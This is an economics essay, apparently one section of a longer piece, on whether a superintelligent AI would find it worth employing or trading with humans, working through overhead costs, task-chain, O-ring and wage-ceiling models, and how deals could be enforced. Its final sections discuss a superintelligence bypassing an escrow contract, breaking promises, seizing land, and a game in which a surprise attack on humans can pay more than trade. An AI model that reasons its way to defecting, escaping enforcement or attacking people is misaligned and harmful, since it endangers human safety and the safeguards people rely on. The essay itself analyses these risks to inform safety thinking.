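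Waiting for a human costs more when machinery has to stop in the meantime. Suppose a human needs an hour to fit a part in a factory where a robot would need 6 minutes, and the stopped machinery could otherwise earn $300 an hour. The extra 54 minutes cost $270, which is more than many human jobs are worth. The AI can think about other things while it waits, but that doesn't reduce this loss. If the AI later finds a way to earn more with the same machinery, the delay will cost even more.

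An AI could avoid some of this by planning. It could order parts from human workshops weeks in advance and keep a stock of them, so that a late delivery doesn't hold anything up. Work that an AI can order in advance therefore suits humans better than work in the middle of a fast process, even if humans are equally good at both.

### The cheapest other way

So far the doctor's work has been worth $200 to the AI, regardless of what else the AI could do. But human work is never worth more to the AI than the cheapest alternative would cost, and one alternative is for the AI to do the job itself. The AI is five times better than the doctor, so suppose it could match an hour of her work in 12 minutes. If an AI hour is worth $2,000, those 12 minutes cost $400, and the doctor's work is still worth $200 to the AI. If an AI hour is worth only $500, they cost $100, and the AI would pay the doctor at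 most $100, even though the patient still gets $200 of benefit.

The table shows how the break-even overhead changes with the value of an AI hour, for a doctor who always succeeds.

| Value of an AI hour | Most the doctor's hour is worth to the AI | Break-even overhead with no pay | Break-even overhead with $80 pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $80 | 12 minutes | None |
| $500 | $100 | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
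| $1,000 | $200 | 12 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| $2,000 | $200 | 6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| $200,000 | $200 | 3.6 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

Up to $1,000 and without pay, explaining and checking must take less of the AI's time than doing the job, as with the lawyer and her secretary. Above $1,000, the AI wouldn't do the job itself, so the alternative to delegating is leaving it undone.

Once the doctor has to earn a living, the trade can carry the most overhead when the price of AI hours is somewhere in the middle. If AI hours are very cheap, the AI can do the job for less than she needs to be paid. If they are very expensive, a few seconds of explanation use up the whole gain. Other numbers would move the peak but wouldn't remove it, as long as the value of the appointment and the doctor's minimum pay stay fixed.

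People disagree about which end of the table an advanced economy would be near. When readers told Smith that he underestimated how cheap computing would get, he replied that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society demands more from AI, so the opportunity cost of an AI hour keeps rising. One critic expects AIs to take over most thinking jobs because there will be no more valuable work for them to do.

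Smith is right that an hour of an AI's time has some opportunity cost as long as it has more than one possible use. But that doesn't mean the opportunity cost must rise. Electric light made people richer and they now use far more of it, yet an extra hour of light is worth very little to most of them. If opportunity costs do rise as Smith expects, they protect human jobs from AI competition, but they also reduce the time an AI can justify spending on managing a human.

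He also expects the value of human work to rise, and imagines people so rich that they readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. That would increase the overhead a trade can carry, which depends on the ratio of the work's value to the value of the AI's time. But if the appointment becomes worth ten times more while an AI hour becomes worth 100 times more, the break-even overhead for unpaid work falls from 6 minutes to 36 seconds.

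The AI may have a cheaper way to replace the doctor than doing her job itself. If a simple machine could do an hour of her work for $5, that hour would be worth at most $5 to the AI, and even if she worked for free, the AI could spend only 9 seconds on her. The machine would also need instructions and checks, so a fair comparison includes the overhead on both sides. The commenter with the toddler suspected that a superintelligence would find its own robots far easier to deal with than people, which seems plausible if it had designed them.

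The ceiling doesn't apply if the customer specifically wants a human. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper on paid work in a world with AGI, lists this as one of its "preference limits."

### Newman's objections

Steve Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith* contains the emails he and Smith exchanged in March 2024. Newman had already objected on his blog that humans would do lower-quality work, that dealing with them would involve transactional overhead, and that they would have trouble adapting when the available jobs changed.

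Lower quality reduces p or v in the formula. That doesn't rule out trade by itself, since the doctor in Smith's example is already five times worse than the AI. A reader defending Smith argued that humans would be worse but much cheaper, and that anyone who wanted an AI instead would have to pay for the other work it gave up.

The same reader answered the overhead objection in the same way, arguing that AIs might be easier to deal with but would all be busy with fusion, quantum computing and curing diseases. Taking one away from that work could cost its owners trillions of dollars. This argument works when a human is choosing between a human doctor and an AI doctor, but not when the AI is the customer, because the AI then has to spend its own valuable time explaining and checking. If an hour of its time is worth trillions, it has a good reason not to do the work itself, but an equally good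 reason not to spend even a second arranging for a human to do it.

Adapting to a new job requires training, and its cost per hour of work depends on how long the skill stays useful. If retraining costs $10,000 and the new job lasts 1,000 hours before AI takes it over, that adds $10 to each hour. If the job lasts 100 hours, it adds $100, half the value of the doctor's appointment. Smith shares this worry about retraining. He imagines medicine switching from humans to AI and back again a decade later, after the medical schools have withered. The reader replied that such a rich world could provide the basics of life for free, so nobody would need to work. Newman answered that this was a case for a policy to support people, and no longer an argument about comparative advantage.

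The published emails are about a more basic question than overhead. Newman asked why a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would keep humans at all. The overlord could put everything into chip factories and the solar panels and mining robots needed to supply them. The opportunity cost of not building another factory would be larger than the opportunity cost that makes it sensible to employ a human.

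Smith compared this to a classroom example in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. He said that comparative advantage protects workers only if there is a "producer-specific constraint", a limit that applies to one producer but not the other. In his essay, the limit was computing power, which AIs need and humans don't. As evidence that this limit would last, he cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman objected that the world could still build more factories, using the previous generation of technology if necessary, and Smith agreed.

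By the end they agreed on four points:

- If something naturally limits the creation and running of ever more AIs, there should be plenty of work for people.
- A government could get the same result with an artificial limit, such as a cap on the energy that goes to data centres.
- Sharing out wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources, would mean that people didn't need jobs.
- If none of this happened, a potentially large part of the population would become very poor.

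Smith added that the last point holds only if AI replaces human skills in every area. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit. So they agreed about the economics and differed mainly in how much they counted on one technical bottleneck.

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* has the same gap. One reader remarked that AGI might never become cheap and scalable enough to replace people, but that Tabarrok never really argues for this. Someone who disagreed with this reader's pessimism conceded the point, and said that running out of jobs need not be bad if automation makes everyone much richer.

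### Smith in 2026, and the horses

In the preface to the 2026 repost, Smith complains that most people thought he was promising plentiful, well-paid jobs however good AI became, when he had said only that this was possible. It could happen if there were limits on the total amount of AI that didn't also apply to humans. He names two, a shortage of computing power and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use, and says that both amount to a limit on data centres. He now reads his essay as an argument for some law limiting data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants.

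This claim is much weaker than the headline suggests. It treats a shortage of land and energy for people as the main danger, and relies partly on governments to prevent it through laws. A government that could enforce such laws would still have some control over AI, so the argument gives little reason to expect safety from a superintelligence that nobody can restrain.

Smith also cites a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. As he describes it, human labour remains a valuable complement to machines until they can do every task, then abruptly becomes a poor substitute for them, and wages fall a long way but not to zero. In the model, scarce land and energy can also push wages down over the long run, while innovation can push them up.

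Smith explains the horses the same way. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things and still lost their jobs to motor vehicles. In his account, urban land for stables and the human time needed to raise and look after horses had become scarce, and once motor vehicles existed, people could use both more profitably for something else. The usual guess is that horses cost too much to feed, but Smith points out that calories were getting cheaper.

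This fits with the point in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* that horses could not opt out. An owner who controls both the horse and the stable will compare keeping the horse with the best other use of the stable.

The time spent looking after horses is overhead in the sense used here, since the stronger party bears it. Suppose a horse does $40 of work a day and its owner spends an hour and a half feeding and grooming it. If the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, the care costs $30 and the horse is worth keeping. Owners didn't get faster at grooming as they got richer, so when their time is worth $30 an hour, the same care costs $45 and the horse loses money, even though it does as much work as before.

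People differ from horses here because they feed, house and educate themselves or one another, so an AI that hired a human for an hour would not have to look after that person for the rest of the day. The comparison is closer for the land a stable occupies, since an AI or its owners could outbid people for land, as in the example of the rented field.

Many readers who disagreed with Tabarrok had also brought up horses, so he replied in a separate post, *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025). He grants that horses must have had some comparative advantage over engines and asks why what happened to horses could not happen to people. Two of his critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, agreed that AGI would not make human labour worthless but thought it might well reduce its value.

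### AI that makes deals cheaper

AI may lower the cost of dealing with humans, which the overhead objection usually takes as given. Shahidi and colleagues observe that the transaction costs Coase used to explain why firms exist are often costs of human labour. If software agents can do the same work for almost nothing, many deals that were too much trouble become worthwhile, and firms may buy things they used to make.

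Two studies give some early evidence on hiring. In one large study, job seekers had better outcomes when an AI interviewed them than when a human employer did. In the other, people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, described in writing which tasks they liked. One participant liked games and puzzles but refused anything that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. A language model then ranked tasks for them, and its rankings of large sets of tasks were more accurate than people's own rankings of smaller sets. An AI looking for workers could use the same method to find people who want the job.

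Making deals easier can also create new overhead. Now that software can write a tailored application in seconds, many firms report receiving several times as many applications as before, and it is harder to pick out the right person. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, although economists once expected easier search to eliminate them. Sorting applications is thinking work, which takes an AI less time as it gets faster, so a flood of applications would probably be less of a problem for an AI than for a personnel department.

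Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a person's inability to say fully what they want from an agent's failure to understand what they said, and they expect better models to reduce only the second. But when an AI gives instructions to a human, the human has to understand them, and humans don't improve with each new model, so misunderstanding may be more persistent. The AI can compensate by explaining better or asking the human to repeat the plan, but both add to the overhead.

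A superintelligence could leave the explaining and checking to a simpler model. If that model used a hundredth of the computing power, an hour of its time would be worth $20. If the doctor always succeeds and earns $80, the simpler model could spend six hours on each appointment before using up the remaining $120. Using the simpler model raises the break-even overhead far more than any plausible improvement in the doctor would.

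However, a model that understands a job well enough to explain it and catch mistakes may be able to do it. If the simpler model could handle the appointment in three hours for $60, the AI would have no reason to pay the doctor $80. The arrangement is more promising for physical work, because a model that can tell from a photograph whether someone has fixed a leaking pipe still needs a pair of hands to fix it.

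## Models of firms that combine humans and AI

The doctor's appointment in the last example was a complete job for one person, but most work is a sequence of steps, each using the result of the one before. One worker's mistakes and questions therefore take up other workers' time. Economists have built several models of firms that divide such work between people and AI. People are in charge in most of these models, so applying them to an AI that employs people takes some inference.

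### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it and check the result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again. The firm can also give the AI several steps in a row, called a chain, and then the worker checks only the output of the last one. The human time this takes, on average, is

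time for one check of the last step ÷ chance that the AI gets every step right

The model treats failures at different steps as independent, so the chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances for each step. A longer chain of steps fails more often, but it needs no checks in the middle. The model also treats the AI's running time as free, as it would be under a flat-rate subscription.

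The paper gives an example with three steps. Its time units are arbitrary, so minutes will do.

| | By hand | One check of the AI's work | Chance the AI succeeds | Average checking time if the AI does only this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two and the AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three, it gets everything right about 26% of the time, so the worker checks the final result about four times, at 4 minutes a check, which takes 15.6 minutes in total. The firm therefore gives step 2 to the AI, even though the AI fails at that step seven times out of ten and a person could do it in about half the time that checking the AI takes. If a person did step 2, the AI would no longer do all three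 steps in a row, and somebody would have to do step 1 by hand or check it separately, which takes at least 25 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that chaining can overturn the logic of comparative advantage, which they assign to whichever of the human and the AI is cheaper at a step considered in isolation. Their result shows that when the steps belong to one product, being relatively good at a step isn't enough to get the work. This doesn't refute Ricardo, whose countries made separate goods and so didn't have to inspect each other's half-finished work.

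The result depends on the assumption that a 4-minute check of the final output reveals a mistake in any of the three steps. This is plausible for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but less so for a report based on the wrong data, which may look fine when finished. According to the paper, chains would still save time if each added step lengthened the check, as long as the extra checking took less time than handling the step separately.

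People can also lose steps to AI suddenly. In a two-step version of the example, the AI takes over the hard step once its general quality passes a threshold, even though it still fails at that step almost six times out of ten and a person would be the better choice for that step alone.

### If the AI does the checking

Throughout the paper, humans check the AI. It has no AI employer that checks humans, so what follows is an inference from its model.

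Suppose each step of a job takes an AI 6 minutes, and an unpaid person gets a step right 80% of the time. Explaining a step and checking the result takes the AI 5 minutes per attempt, or 6.25 minutes on average including repeats, so the AI saves a little time by doing the step itself. Now suppose it can explain three consecutive steps as one assignment and check only the end result, still in 5 minutes. The person gets all three right 51% of the time, so delegating them together takes the AI 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes to do them itself. The person is therefore worth hiring for the three steps together, though not for a single step.

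If this is right, people in a firm run by an AI would do better taking over whole stretches of work. An AI might leave everything that happens on a building site to a human crew, but never ask a human to do the fourth of nine steps in a calculation. People would be at a disadvantage, however, because they would normally want pay for each attempt, and here they need about two attempts. In the paper's model, the AI's failed attempts cost nothing.

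The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows made of the same four steps, two of which suit the AI fairly well. When the suitable steps alternate with the others, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. When the suitable steps are next to each other, the AI does both and the work takes about 24 minutes. Similarly, an AI assigning steps to people would have less use for them if the steps that suited them were scattered among its own.

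### What a hand-off costs

A hand-off is the point at which one worker, human or AI, passes unfinished work to another. It takes time because the next worker has to learn what has happened so far, why, and what state the work is in. In Demirer and colleagues' model, that time depends on where in the work the hand-off occurs. A finished design is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over partway through a design would have to reconstruct much of what the first worker had in mind.

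In one model, a worker's wage rises with every skill the job requires, and the firm pays that wage for the whole job, even while most of those skills are idle. The cost of each job is its total skill multiplied by its total time. Giving each task to a specialist therefore saves wages but adds hand-offs. In one example, three tasks need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. A hand-off takes 3 units of time after the first task and half a unit after the second.

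| Who does what | Cost if hand-offs are free | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, another for task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One worker for task 1, another for tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One worker for everything | 30 | 30 |

Hand-offs double the cost of the best arrangement, from 9 to 18. The hand-off after the first task alone costs 9, as much as all the productive work done by three specialists. This is partly because the most skilled worker has to do the explaining. An AI employer would usually face the same problem, since its time would be the most valuable in the firm.

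The paper's everyday example is a professor who wipes the board during a lecture, for the same reason that the lawyer types her own short letters. AI could make hand-offs take less effort by writing the accompanying summaries and documentation, which would let firms divide work more finely.

### Evidence from real workflows

Demirer and colleagues tested the chain model, except for the part about hand-offs. Their main source was O\*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They combined it with data on which of those tasks people already bring to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. O\*NET doesn't record the order of the tasks, so they had a language model generate a plausible order. They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had listed in order.

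In both sources, AI's tasks come in longer runs than they would in a random order. The average run is 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, so most runs are a single task. When the same kind of task appears in several occupations, AI is 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to do it in the occupations where it also does the task immediately before or after. Whether AI does the tasks two places away makes almost no difference.

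The model also predicts that AI does less of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered. This held for the business processes, but for the occupations the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the language model inferred the order of steps too inaccurately for the effect to appear. That may be so, but the business data also have a weakness, because their labels for AI use come from matching each step to the most similar O\*NET task.

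These are correlations, and the data don't show whether anyone checked the work in the middle of a run. People might bring neighbouring tasks to a chatbot because they already have it open. The tests give some support to the chain model as a description of how people use AI, but none of them involves an AI deciding whether to use people.

### Workers who ask for help

A firm can also save its experts' time by letting workers ask for help only when they are stuck. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to an older model of this kind. Workers take on jobs, each of which poses a problem, and solvers answer the questions of workers who can't solve theirs. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that person can solve alone. If a whole job takes one unit of time, each request for help takes up h units of the solver's time, whether or not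 the solver knows the answer. The number of workers a solver can support, n(z), follows from

h × n(z) × (1 − z) = 1

If the workers can solve 80% of their problems and h is one half, each worker uses a tenth of the solver's time, so one solver can support ten of them.

An AI can take either role. If it knows about as much as today's workers, it does routine jobs and takes its hard problems to human experts. If it knows as much as today's experts, it answers the questions of the people who know least. In that second case, with the value of a solved problem set at 1, a human worker earns

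wage = a × (1 − h × (1 − z))

where a is the share of problems the AI can solve. This is the break-even formula again, solved for pay. With the AI's help, the worker produces a on average. The worker uses h × (1 − z) of the AI's time, and a unit of that time is also worth a, because the AI could have spent it on a job of its own. The wage is what remains after paying for the overhead. If the AI can solve 85% of problems and h is one half, a person who could solve only 20% alone earns 0.51, more than twice what that person could produce without help.

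Ide and Talamàs treat an AI that can solve every problem as a separate case, because some wages change abruptly at that point. As long as the AI fails at a few problems, the best human experts can earn a lot by solving them for many AIs. With h at one half, a person who can solve everything earns 2, however rarely the AI fails. Once the AI never fails, nobody needs that person's answers, and the wage drops to 1, the price of an AI. Under the formula, a person who can't solve anything still earns 0.5. So when the AI knows at least as much as the best human, everyone still has a job as a worker who asks an AI for help.

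This optimistic prediction holds only if there are more jobs than people and AIs to do them. In an extension of the model, computing power becomes so plentiful that jobs become scarce, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, which includes all humans if the AI knows more than any of them.

The model also assumes that h is below 1, meaning that helping someone always takes the AI less time than doing the whole job. The transaction-cost objection disputes this. If answering a question took three times as long as doing the job, any worker who got stuck more than a third of the time would use up more of the AI's time than they saved.

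In a later paper, *The Turing Valley*, the same economists (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) drop this assumption and let every referral take as long as a new job. The AI tries each problem first and passes its failures to humans, who are better than it in one respect and worse in another. If the two can't combine partial solutions, the human's wage equals the share of referred problems that the human can solve. Suppose the AI fails at 40 problems out of 100 and a human can solve 20 of those 40, so the wage is 0.5. Then the AI improves and can solve 12 of the 40, including only 2 that the human could have solved. The human now solves 18 of the remaining 28 and earns 0.64, because the better AI passes on fewer problems that the human can't solve.

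A person can be worth consulting even when it saves no time, if the person can solve something the AI can't. But if a superintelligence were faster than people and could solve every problem they can, asking them would be pointless.

### When one error spoils everything

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) studies production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the result. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Kremer's formula, which *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) restates, multiplies the workers' outputs instead of adding them.

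Suppose a product worth $1,000 needs ten steps, each done by a different worker, and a mistake at any step makes it worthless. If every worker succeeds 99% of the time, the product comes out right 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time. If one of the ten succeeds only 90% of the time, this falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.9 = 82.2%. The weaker worker costs the firm $82 per product on average, even if that worker's step takes only a minute.

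The same worker would do less damage in a weaker team. If the other nine also succeeded only 90% of the time, having a tenth worker at 90% instead of 99% would cost the firm only $35 per product. This is why Kremer's model predicts that careful workers end up working with one another. That is bad news for people who hope to work alongside a superintelligence, because if the other nine steps almost never fail, a person who succeeds 90% of the time loses the firm nearly $100 per product, or nearly $100,000 if the product is worth $1 million.

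Checking can prevent most of this damage. If the AI catches and repairs nine out of ten of the person's mistakes, the step succeeds 99% of the time and the firm recovers the $82, so it should spend at most that much on checking and repairs. This overhead probably rises with the value of the product, because it is worth catching more mistakes when each one costs more.

In much work, though not all, a mistake in one part can spoil the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of "a drummer who is mostly on the beat". According to the reference article *O-Ring Theory*, the model assumes that several low-skilled workers can't replace one high-skilled worker. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds foolproof jobs, in which two mediocre workers get as much done as one excellent one. Cleaning the cafeteria floor in Grace's essay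 is such a job, since a missed crumb doesn't spoil the rest of the floor. An AI could use error-prone humans for foolproof work with very little checking.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to the tasks within a single job. The job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

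Suppose a worker has ten hours for two tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.1 to its quality. Five hours on each gives a product of quality 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can put all ten hours into the other, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The product is better even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb reject the usual method of judging each task separately. They also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

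With the roles reversed, this would favour trade. An AI with limited time might give a task to a human who does it worse, so that the AI can concentrate on other tasks. But this works only if the AI can't get more time by running another copy of itself.

### A ceiling on wages

The model of wages that Econlib cites comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect it to the argument about ants and to an AI's opportunity costs. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power is always limited but keeps growing. In the long run a worker then earns at most

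wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to reproduce the work

If reproducing an hour of someone's work takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit costs $2, that person can earn at most $20 an hour. We found this limit for a single job earlier, by comparing the doctor with the cheapest alternative. Restrepo shows that it holds for the whole economy, and that people do best in the work hardest for computers to reproduce.

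The formula contains no overhead, because it assumes an hour of human work replaces the computing power it saves. If the AI also has to spend 4 units explaining the job and checking the result, hiring the person saves only 6 units instead of 10, and the most it can pay at $2 a unit is $12. If it has to spend 10 units or more, it can't pay anything. That limit is the same whatever computing power costs, but the most the worker can earn falls with the price, from $12 to $1.20 at 20 cents a unit.

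In Restrepo's model, competition raises wages for work that AIs also do until a person costs the employer as much as the computing power that could do the same work. The employer then gains nothing by hiring the person, so any overhead has to come out of the wage. Trade between a very large country and a small one is similar. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory doesn't require both countries to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative prices. At those prices, the gains from trade go to the small country, so the large one has almost no reason to trade if doing so involves any trouble.

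Supplementary work, Restrepo's term for work the economy can keep growing without, leaves more room for overhead. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality and live performance. So many people may be available for such work that their wages stay below the ceiling, which is the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Replacing them then isn't worthwhile, and the gap can pay for explaining and checking.

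Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, work as before, and earn the old wages. But they would need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if they have to compete with AIs for scarce resources. He thinks this problem is limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The example of the field that is worth ten times more to an AI than to its human tenant suggests that the problem could be more serious.

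Even if wages hold up, they become a tiny share of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. At those figures, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computation, so even a slight inconvenience in dealing with people could outweigh what an AI would gain from their work.

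### What changes when an AI can copy itself

The reason people keep some of the work differs between models, and some of these reasons would not apply to a superintelligence that can copy itself.

| Model | Why people still have work | With a superintelligence that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | AI makes mistakes, and people check it | Copies could do both the work and the checking |
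| Ide and Talamàs (2025) | There are more jobs than people and AIs | Fails if copies can fill all the jobs |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Workers concentrate on the tasks that machines have not taken over | A copy could concentrate on each task |
| Restrepo | Computing power is limited | Still holds, but pay may be very low |

Kremer's model is missing from the table because it gives no reason to employ people in a world with AI. The model multiplies together the quality of the tasks needed to make a product, and this follows from the nature of the product, whoever makes it. It would therefore apply to a superintelligence too, and human mistakes would reduce the product's value by more as the AI's own work improved.

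Copying software is almost free, but each copy needs computing power to run. Restrepo, like Ide and Talamàs, already assumes that AI can run on all available computing power, so copying alone doesn't overturn their results. If more computing power would still be useful once the copies are running, human work saves valuable computing power. If the AI runs out of jobs worth doing before it runs out of computing power, the assumption behind Ide and Talamàs's optimistic prediction fails, and people lose their jobs even if they are easy to instruct. Smith and Newman disagreed about this same issue when they discussed limits on AI.

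The chain model's assumption that failures are independent may also be false. In the model, an AI that gets a step wrong has the same chance of success on its next attempt. But identical copies could make the same mistake every time, and a copy that checked the work could overlook it for the same reason. People make different mistakes, so a superintelligence might keep some people for a second opinion. They would have to recognise errors in work they may not understand, and it is doubtful that they could do this for most of a superintelligence's work.

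Restrepo, like Ide and Talamàs, assumes that many employers compete for workers. This competition pushes wages up to the ceiling, because an employer who offered less than a person's work was worth would lose that person to another employer. If a single superintelligence controlled most of the computing power, it would have no rivals to outbid and could offer just enough to make the job slightly better than the person's outside option. Any savings from explaining jobs faster or checking them more cheaply would then go to the AI, not to its workers.

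## Enforcing a deal when one side is far stronger

When an AI offers people just enough pay to make a job worthwhile, each side still has to make sure the other keeps the deal. A superintelligence could check most human work and punish anyone who cheats, so its main problem in relying on humans is the cost of enforcement. Humans who rely on a superintelligence have a harder problem, because they may be unable to punish it however much they spend.

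### Payment, deposits and courts

Traders who distrust each other have several ways to make cheating harder. They differ in how much language and how much power they require.

| Device | Whom it protects | Language it needs | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on delivery | The buyer | Enough to agree on what counts as delivery | The seller needs some way to make the buyer pay |
| Payment in advance | The seller | The same | The buyer needs some way to get the work or the money back |
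| Checking the result instead of the effort | The buyer | Enough to describe a good result | None |
| Deposit with a third party | Both | Enough to state when the holder should release it | A holder that neither side can rob or ignore |
| Courts | Both | A lot, to draft the contract and argue about it | A court stronger than either side |

Payment on delivery suits an AI that buys human work, because looking at a photograph of a finished eight-hour job takes seconds, while watching the job takes all eight hours. Payment on delivery works badly when faults appear late, as with foundations that crack after five years. In those cases the AI might also want a deposit from the worker.

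*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) points out that all parties to a contract must understand the promises in it, and describes the meaning of words as a major source of fragility in law. Someone buying bread only has to recognise a loaf, but a court may have to decide what "fresh" meant. Humans and AI share enough language to use every device in the table, but humans may lack the power listed in the last column.

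Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a deposit scheme for software agents in which neither side has to trust the other. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. A program called the Airlock holds the €300 fee. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, which caps spending at €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. If the proof is wrong, the Airlock blocks the action. Once the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

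A proof can be hard to find but is easy to check, and here the agent has to find it. Most of the work therefore falls on the side with more computing power, which is convenient for humans who hire an AI. Someone still has to write the contract in a formal language, and Ciliberto and colleagues admit that enforcing it doesn't help if its terms are wrong. They hope reusable templates will make contracts easier to write.

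The scheme protects the family from a dishonest agent only while the Airlock is the agent's only way to act on the passport, the money or the bookings. That assumption seems reasonable for a travel agent, but it is much less reasonable for a superintelligence with its own computers. Such a system could take the passport from the consulate without using the Airlock.

A promise can also fail without dishonesty. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies AI agents that promise what they cannot deliver. An agent that runs only when a user writes to it can't keep a promise to check back tomorrow unless it arranges to be run again then. This problem should be fairly easy to fix, unlike the problem of an AI that could keep its promise but prefers not to.

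### Saboteurs

Checking results protects an AI from lazy workers better than from people who want to do harm. One LessWrong reader of Grace's essay expected that an AI would claim large parts of the Earth and offer people the chance to leave before it drove them out. The reader thought some people would be so insulted that they would devote themselves to sabotage, even with no hope of winning. The reader guessed that between 0.1% and 20% of people would react this way, depending on the population, and would likewise refuse to trade with ants if one in a hundred might chew through the electrical wires.

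Even a small share of saboteurs can make hiring people unprofitable for an AI. Suppose the AI gains $50 from each honest worker, after wages and overhead, and loses $10,000 to each saboteur. If 0.1% of workers are saboteurs, it gains about $40 per worker on average. At 1% it loses about $50 per worker, and at 20% it loses $1,960. The break-even share is about 0.5%, because one saboteur cancels the gain from 200 honest workers.

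The AI could screen applicants. If 1% of them are saboteurs, a test that rejects 90% of saboteurs and 5% of honest people turns the average loss of $50 per applicant into a gain of $37, minus the cost of the test. The AI could also give people jobs where they can't do much damage. If a saboteur can destroy only $500 worth of property, the AI makes money as long as fewer than 9% of workers are saboteurs. Surveillance has the same effect if it is cheap and lets the AI stop the damage early, and a superintelligence could probably watch a building site for very little money. But a patient saboteur may pass the test and behave well until given an important job, so these measures work better for cleaning floors than for running power stations.

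The guess of up to 20% also concerns people who have just received an ultimatum, and people who apply for a paid job are presumably less hostile. Refusing to hire anyone also wouldn't get rid of saboteurs, so an AI should count only the extra damage that a job lets them do.

Screening helps much less if the AI wants everyone in a region to leave, because it can't choose whom to deal with. The risk of sabotage is therefore a stronger objection to an agreement with a whole population than to hiring individuals.

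### Contracts that an AI could enforce

At present, an AI has little reason to rely on humans either. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI cannot make enforceable contracts, so people can break a deal with it without penalty. Its owner can also take whatever it earns. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a partial remedy in which human intermediaries make an enforceable contract on the AI's behalf and promise to pass the benefit on to it. No court would enforce that promise, so the AI has to trust the intermediaries instead of the other party.

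Salib and Goldstein, who teach law and philosophy, argue that AI systems should be allowed to make contracts themselves. They explain why with a game between a buyer and a seller. Each gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if there is no exchange. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both expect to be cheated and neither negotiates. If a court makes a cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2 and honesty becomes the better choice.

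Enforcement matters for the transaction-cost objection because, without it, the parties expect to gain nothing from bargaining. The break-even overhead is then zero, so bargaining would not be worthwhile for an AI even if it could explain a job in a millisecond.

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate their earnings, and the right to sue people who harm them. They would not give AI systems the right to copy themselves without oversight, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private, since these rights could upset the balance of power.

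Their larger aim is to prevent a war between humans and misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals that humans don't want. The two sides cannot rely on a treaty not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce a series of smaller contracts, such as one to supply a vaccine in exchange for some computing power. In their model, a surprise attack brings the winner 5,000 once and ends the game, whereas each honest exchange brings each side 3. After 1,667 exchanges, trade has brought each side more than an attack would have.

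In this model, peace has a higher payoff than attacking mainly because its payoffs accumulate while the payoff from an attack is fixed. Even two parties who never traded but left each other alone would get 1 per round, and so have more than 5,000 after 5,001 rounds. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking has the higher payoff.

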